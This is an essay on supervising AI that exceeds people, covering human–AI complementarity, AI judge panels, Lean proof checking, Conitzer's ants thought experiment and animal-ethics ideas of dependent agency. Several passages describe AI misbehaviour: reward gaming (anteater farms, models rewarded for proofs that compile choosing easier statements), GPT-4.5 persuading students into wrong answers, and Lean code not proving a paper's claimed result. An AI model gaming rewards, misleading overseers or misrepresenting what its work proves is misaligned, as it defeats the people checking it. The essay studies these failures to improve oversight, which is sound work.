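A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone when they make different mistakes, which is called *human–AI complementarity*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on checking facts in AI-written answers. Using the AI rater's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either set of ratings alone.

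One way to supervise an AI model that knows more than people do is to accept its verdict when it is confident and ask a person when it isn't. Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims and judges 900 correctly. It is unsure about 100 of the 1,000 and judges 55 of those correctly. If people would judge 65 of the same 100 correctly, handing those claims over raises the total from 900 to 910. The method can't correct the other 55 mistakes, because the model was confident about those claims and no person checked them.

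Later results suggest that such gains are usually small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining judgements in this way added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI model's accuracy. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points.

This contrasts sharply with Bowman's ten-point gain in 2022, though the tasks differed and Bowman's participants talked to the model instead of answering separately. In 2022 the people and the model were each wrong about a third of the time or more, so they had many chances to correct each other. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes that an ordinary person would catch. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the approach needs people and models to make different errors, and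 some way to exploit the difference. Exploiting it is hard when the model's confidence is the only clue to which of them is right.

Mixing different AI models can help for the same reason. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different invented backgrounds, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

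AI can also help people make their own judgements, but the form of help matters. Jain and colleagues found that an AI fact-checking assistant made people more accurate. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. Participants in Bowman's reading task had also learned to ask the model for quotations, which they could check themselves. Oversight tools should probably show the evidence first and withhold the AI's verdict until the person has formed a view. This requires evidence the person can understand. A layperson can confirm the date of a battle from a search result, but may find a physicist's calculation as hard to assess as the conclusion it supports.

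### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians who write their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language introduced in 2013, don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of an argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on.

A Lean file states a theorem in exact terms and then gives the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by the rules of logic. If one step fails, the proof doesn't compile. The check is unaffected by a confident tone or an elegant layout, which can sway human raters. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

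Translating a proof into Lean used to take specialists a lot of work. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), recent AI models have made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers this way. The same models can write both the mathematics and the Lean code, and Lean's kernel can check the proof without relying on the models to be right about either.

OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the withdrawn papers did, as *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, points out. A Lean proof that relied on the wrong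 sign would not have compiled, so checking the argument and the construction in Lean would have exposed the error.

### What a person still has to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't confirm that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for any whole number *n* of at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy:

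aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers, and it would look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

That slip is fairly safe, because the missing proof would reveal it. A slip that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the file required *a* and *b* to be positive and equal, the statement would be true and much simpler to prove. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that result might think it covered Fermat's theorem. Rewarding an AI model for proofs that compile would encourage such statements, even if nobody intended it.

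Sometimes the mismatch between a paper and its Lean code is obvious. Xena counts 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper instead. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

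A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the formal statement with the intended one easily, as in the Fermat example, which is only two lines long. The comparison is laborious when the statement uses concepts that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, doesn't yet define. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure that its statement is correct, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no known careful check of the most exotic of these, and suggests that the best evidence for them is that the proof succeeded. Wrong definitions would probably have made such an intricate theorem unprovable, so the proof is evidence that they are right, but formal proof was supposed to replace this kind of indirect reassurance.

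Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have faults. Lean has had at least one "soundness bug", a flaw that could let a false proof through. Independent checkers reduce that risk because they are unlikely to have the same bug.

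Even so, understanding the question and the definitions is a much smaller task than following an argument that may run to hundreds of pages. People who could never have found or followed the proof can often understand the question and the definitions, so formal proof is the best substitute for expert judgement among these methods.

### Work that has no such checker

Formal proof requires an exact statement of what counts as success. Software comes close to allowing this, because a programmer can run tests, as Elasky and colleagues did to mark their programming problems, or in some cases prove that a program meets a written specification. But tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, which is how the faulty programs in Wen's experiment got past their raters. A specification can also leave out something the user wanted.

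For many other tasks, nobody can write the specification. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of summarizing long documents, summarizing what a coding agent has done, doing open-ended research, and making decisions that trade one value against another. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and designing scientific experiments. A proof also cannot settle facts about the world. Lean could verify the statistics in a trial of a new painkiller for newborns, but not whether the babies' scores reflected their pain.

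Developers who use debate, critics or weak teachers on such tasks are relying on results from mathematics, code and quizzes, where researchers could look up the answers. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings carry over. Researchers could learn more with little effort by planting known errors in work of this kind. For example, a tester could delete an important event from an agent's log summary and see whether the judge notices with and without a critic. The tester would then know the answer, as a sandwich test requires, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

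Developers can also separate the parts of a task that a computer can check. If an AI model summarises a 10,000-line log and supports each claim with a quotation, a short program can confirm that every quotation appears in the log. The reader then only has to judge whether the quotations support the claims, which takes minutes. Checking for important omissions is much harder, because an omitted event has no quotation to check.

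## When the affected party cannot grasp the options

A mathematician who can't follow a long proof can usually still read the theorem and say whether it is the one they wanted. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is concerned with AI that would have options people couldn't imagine. Nobody can give an example of such an option, since anyone who described it would have imagined it. So in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and asks what the ants should have told the humans to do.

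In Conitzer's scenario, humans must do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, rather than care for them as a kind zookeeper would. He assumes that each kind of control is technically possible and asks whether the ants would be well served if it worked. He rules out improving the ants' brains and leaves aside whether humans, or AI, ought to be servants at all.

### Seven sets of rules

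Conitzer presents the possibilities as seven imagined memoirs, each by a human living under different rules.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Help with familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never develop science, and can't help when a disease destroys colonies |
| Whatever earns a reward, which is the satisfaction of killing anteaters near ants | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
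| Study in their spare time, but help only with familiar tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give the ants information, but never act | They can point out food and predators, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways ants recognise | They steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves "sacred" things, such as the ant hill, unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which can never leave Earth because their hills would have to change |
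| What ants would want if they understood | A council argues over rival theories, and decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

In familiar stories about AI going wrong, such as the one where it turns everything into paperclips, the reader can see what was wrong with the instruction. Conitzer's ants, by contrast, could not have foreseen the anteater farms or understood an explanation of them afterwards. The raters who approved faulty programs after RLHF were better off than the ants, because someone could have shown them the fault.

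The anteater farms are the more serious failure because they leave the ants worse off than if humans had never served them. Humans who only give advice fail to help, but they do no harm, since the fungus would have killed the ants anyway. A cautious designer might therefore settle for an AI system that only answers questions, like the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Conitzer accepts that some people may settle for such limits, but wants them to acknowledge what they are giving up.

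He also doubts that the limits would hold. Humans who are allowed only to redirect ants could send them towards an anteater, then kill it at the last moment to collect the reward. People might eventually give in to the temptation to let a question-answering AI take actions. Protecting sacred concepts is also difficult, because a concept may not correspond to anything real. If people care about what happens to ghosts, an AI system that knows there are none has no obvious way to respect their wishes.

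### If AI does not get that far ahead

Conitzer concludes that the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to work on AI that is to people as people are to ants. He suggests that aligning such AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. One of those problems is whether there are facts about right and wrong, as moral realism holds. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them, and people could worry less about the instructions they give it. He doesn't recommend giving up, since computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly in a reasonable time.

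He also allows that many researchers may have a less extreme future in mind, for which their methods could be valuable:

- AI might end up only somewhat beyond the best human experts, so that people could still contribute to decisions with effort and help.
- It might far exceed people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and not in others.
- It might imitate people well without understanding much. This is harder to believe now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics.
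- It might fall short of superintelligence itself but be able to build a superintelligent successor.
- It might understand everything except what it is like to be a person, in which case people would still have something to tell it.

Conitzer sees little reason for confidence in the first possibility, because humans may never be able to understand some important things. His example is quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively a century after its development.

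The example also supports the opposite view. Engineers use quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips, relying on mathematics and instruments where intuition fails. People can learn a subject in stages, write down what they have learned, and divide a problem among thousands of specialists. Ants can't learn about infection in any of these ways.

People also don't need to understand how something works to decide whether they want it. A patient who knows no chemistry can choose a drug after hearing how likely it is to cure them and what side effects it has. If someone could have told the ants "this powder will stop your colony dying", and tried it on one colony first, the ants could have agreed to the antifungal. Much of what they lose in the memoirs comes from being unable to understand that sentence.

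But language also makes people easier to mislead. A human could not talk an ant into accepting an anteater farm, but GPT-4.5 talked many students into wrong answers about physics and logic. People would have to rely on the AI's own description of the consequences, perhaps checked by debate or critics. Some consequences might also be impossible to describe adequately in human terms. The ant analogy therefore seems too pessimistic when an AI achieves familiar results in unfamiliar ways, and more accurate when the results themselves are unfamiliar.

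Unlike the ants, people can also decide not to build such an AI system until they know how to instruct it. Conitzer leaves this option out of his definition of alignment.

### Would an ant that understood still be an ant?

The council's method resembles substituted judgement, in which a surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate can draw on views the patient once had about medical treatment. The council has no such evidence to test its theories against, because no ant has ever understood relativity.

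Conitzer doubts that the council's question is meaningful, because ants that understood the options would have to be different from real ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard raise a similar doubt about people with intellectual disabilities. They see no reason why a patient's present preferences should match those of someone with full information or entirely different mental abilities.

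The question of what an animal would choose is easier to answer when understanding its options would not change its aims. Ants already flee predators and feed their colonies, so to judge whether they would want the antifungal, the council only has to imagine that they have learned of another way to stay alive.

Travelling at nearly the speed of light serves no aim that ants have. The council thinks they might like it because time would pass more slowly for them, letting them watch other colonies develop at high speed. An ant would need some curiosity about the future to want that, so whether it would want the trip depends on how the council imagines that curiosity. The council could imagine an ant that loves the journey or one that misses its colony, and nothing about real ants shows which is right. An ant that understood relativity might also find ant hills dull, which would make its wishes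 a poor guide to looking after an ant hill.

A narrower rule would let humans use any means, but only for aims that ants already pursue. That would permit the antifungal and rule out the spaceships. It would still be risky, because the anteater farms also began with a real aim, getting rid of anteaters. Humans would have to judge their work by how whole colonies fared rather than by how many anteaters they killed. The rule would also prevent the ants from acquiring new aims, which would be a much greater loss for people in the ants' position.

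### Acting through someone who knows you

Disability theorists start instead from what a person shows. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compare a helper to an artificial leg, which does some of the work of walking while the wearer chooses where to go. A helper can likewise do some of a person's reasoning and communicating without replacing that person's idea of a good life. This is *dependent agency*, in which a person acts through a relationship with someone who knows and responds to them.

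Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka applied the idea to domesticated animals in their book *Zoopolis* (2011). In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), they argue that humans owe these animals membership of a shared society because humans bred them to be dependent. Membership includes health care, retirement from work, and consideration of the animals' interests when people make the rules. They also object that welfare researchers usually take for granted the purpose for which humans keep animals. Researchers may ask whether pigs being fattened for slaughter are less stressed in pens or in stalls, but not whether pigs want anything to do with us.

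To find out what animals want, people have to give them options and respond to what they do. In *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka describe sanctuaries for former farm animals where people watch how the animals use the land, then build a larger pond or more shelters accordingly. They also describe a troop of olive baboons in which tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, and young males who joined from other troops adopted the same habits. In Meijer's interview *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson says the baboons judged this way of living through experience, not abstract deliberation.

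The baboon example offers a partial answer to the problem facing Conitzer's council. The baboons didn't have to understand a theory of peaceful societies to prefer living in one. If an animal can safely try an option and then go back, people don't need to guess what it would choose if it understood. This doesn't work for a vaccination, because the animal feels the needle but never learns about the disease it avoided. It also doesn't work for the ants' spaceship, because the colony they left would have aged or died by the time they returned.

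Dependent agency also requires the affected party to have a view that the helper can express. In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan accept that helpers can increase many people's autonomy, but they argue that helpers can't secure moral and political equality for humans with the most radical cognitive limitations, such as those who lack self-consciousness. Kymlicka and Donaldson think people can share citizenship only with animals capable of trust, communication and cooperation with them, which excludes cobras and blue whales, and presumably ants. In their dealings with AI, people would be more like dogs or oxen than ants, because they can at least make many of their wishes known.

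### Two oxen and their interpreters

Kymlicka and Donaldson use the story of Bill and Lou to show how an interpreter can go wrong. The two oxen ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. After Lou injured his leg, Bill wouldn't work with a new partner, and the college decided to kill them and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them at no cost, but the college refused, arguing in part that the oxen would find the move too stressful.

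Kymlicka and Donaldson reasonably dismiss this as a self-serving interpretation. Yet they generously interpret Bill's refusal as a wish to retire with Lou, when he may only have disliked the new ox or the unfamiliar way it pulled. They admit that nobody knows whether the pair enjoyed ploughing. Someone could have learned more by letting Bill choose, over several weeks, between the yoke, the meadow with Lou and the meadow alone.

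McCarthy and Howard suggest how to hold such an interpreter to account. They discuss Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little, and who worries about replacing his voice with her own. For a decision to respect someone like Charlie, they set five conditions:

- The helper can justify the decision publicly by what the person cares about.
- The person has had a chance to contest both the decision and the helper's authority.
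- Nothing the person does can be interpreted as contesting it.
- The person has regular opportunities to confirm that this is the right helper.
- The person can reject the helper without giving a reason.

They also want third parties, such as a doctor or social worker, to form their own view of what the person wants and to challenge the helper if the helper's view differs. An outsider could have tested the college's claim about Bill and Lou by taking them on a short trip and watching for signs of stress.

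These conditions would catch many careless or selfish interpreters, but somebody still has to decide whether a gesture counts as an objection. McCarthy and Howard also think third parties should generally defer to the helper if they can't resolve a disagreement. That is risky because a helper can be as sincere as the facilitators were and still be wrong. A blind test should settle the disagreement where one is possible.

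### Why it depends on goodwill

Good rules still need people who are willing to enforce them. Kymlicka and Donaldson write that shared citizenship "depends on the good will of humans", because domesticated animals can't vote, organise or effectively resist. They answer that people can learn to listen to animals, but learning how doesn't make people willing to do it.

People with disabilities have more legal protection, but it can still fail them. McCarthy and Howard criticise a 2007 ruling by a US federal appeals court about patients who had never had the legal capacity to make medical decisions. The court held that others should decide in good faith according to the patients' best interests, and that they didn't have to consider what the patients wanted. McCarthy and Howard say the patients had expressed clear wishes about surgery.

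The political theorist Bauböck argues in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* that people and animals may treat each other as equals in a small sanctuary, but that states make the laws that determine what the sanctuary can do, and animals can't take part in making those laws.

If AI became as powerful as Conitzer imagines, people would depend on its goodwill. An AI system that interpreted their wishes might listen carefully and let them object, but they could not force it to. Dependent agency describes how a well-disposed AI system should treat people who don't understand their options, but not how to make it well disposed. Outside checks would also be harder. Outsiders could judge the college's claims about Bill and Lou because, being human, they understood the options as well as the college did. If only AI systems understood an option, only other AI systems could check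 the interpreter.

### Broad values or exact instructions

Animal advocates face a version of the ants' problem when they consider what to teach AI about animals. A forum post from 2026, Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, arranges possible instructions from broad values to specific outcomes. Its author gives a level of confidence in several of them:

| Instruction | Confidence that it is right |
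| --- | --- |
| Treat sentient beings with compassion | 99.9% |
| Treat animals as sentient, using the best evidence about how much they can feel | 98% |
| Work to reduce suffering and increase happiness | 85% |
| Work to abolish killing animals for food, clothing and research | 70% |

More specific instructions depend on facts that nobody knows well. The post cites an estimate that a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering is between 0.005 and 1.031 times a human's. An AI system that relied on a fixed number from that range could make enormous mistakes.

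Anima International proposes looking for the "minimum viable values", the smallest set that would lead AI to create a good future for animals. One candidate is to extend compassion and fairness to every being capable of suffering or autonomy, and leave harder questions to more capable AI. Specifying which beings are included is essential because, as Anima International notes, many intelligent people believe deeply in compassion but give animals almost no weight.

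Whether to leave the harder questions to AI depends partly on moral realism, as it did for Conitzer. If every sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same moral conclusions, people could do great harm by locking in their own mistakes. If not, they have no reason to trust the AI's conclusions over their own. The post's author thinks intelligence alone won't produce compassion, but would be relieved to hand over questions such as which lives are worth living.

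Current training methods also can't teach an AI model to hold a value with exactly 85% confidence. Developers can instead reward good decisions in particular cases, such as buying higher-welfare eggs at a reasonable extra cost. Nobody knows whether a model trained this way would decide well about something very different, such as whether to use gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) to end predation.

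The post assumes that AI will eventually make these decisions because keeping humans involved would only make the decisions worse. A reader objected that AI may become much better at predicting consequences without earning the right to choose the goals. The author largely agreed, but expects people to get so used to deferring to AI that they let it choose the goals too.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach suggests also instructing an AI system to offer animals alternatives and act on their responses. The system could do this without knowing how a hen's pleasure compares with a person's. This would work best for reversible changes, such as a new kind of henhouse. Gene drives would need much stronger justification, because people might not be able to undo them if the animals fared badly.

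Even an instruction to respect animals' choices has a loophole. The post mentions that future AI might provide animals engineered to enjoy life in factory farms. Hens bred to like a cage would choose it, so the cage would pass a preference test, much as culling left only cows that were willing to use the milking robots. An AI system would also need a rule against changing animals to make them choose what suits us.
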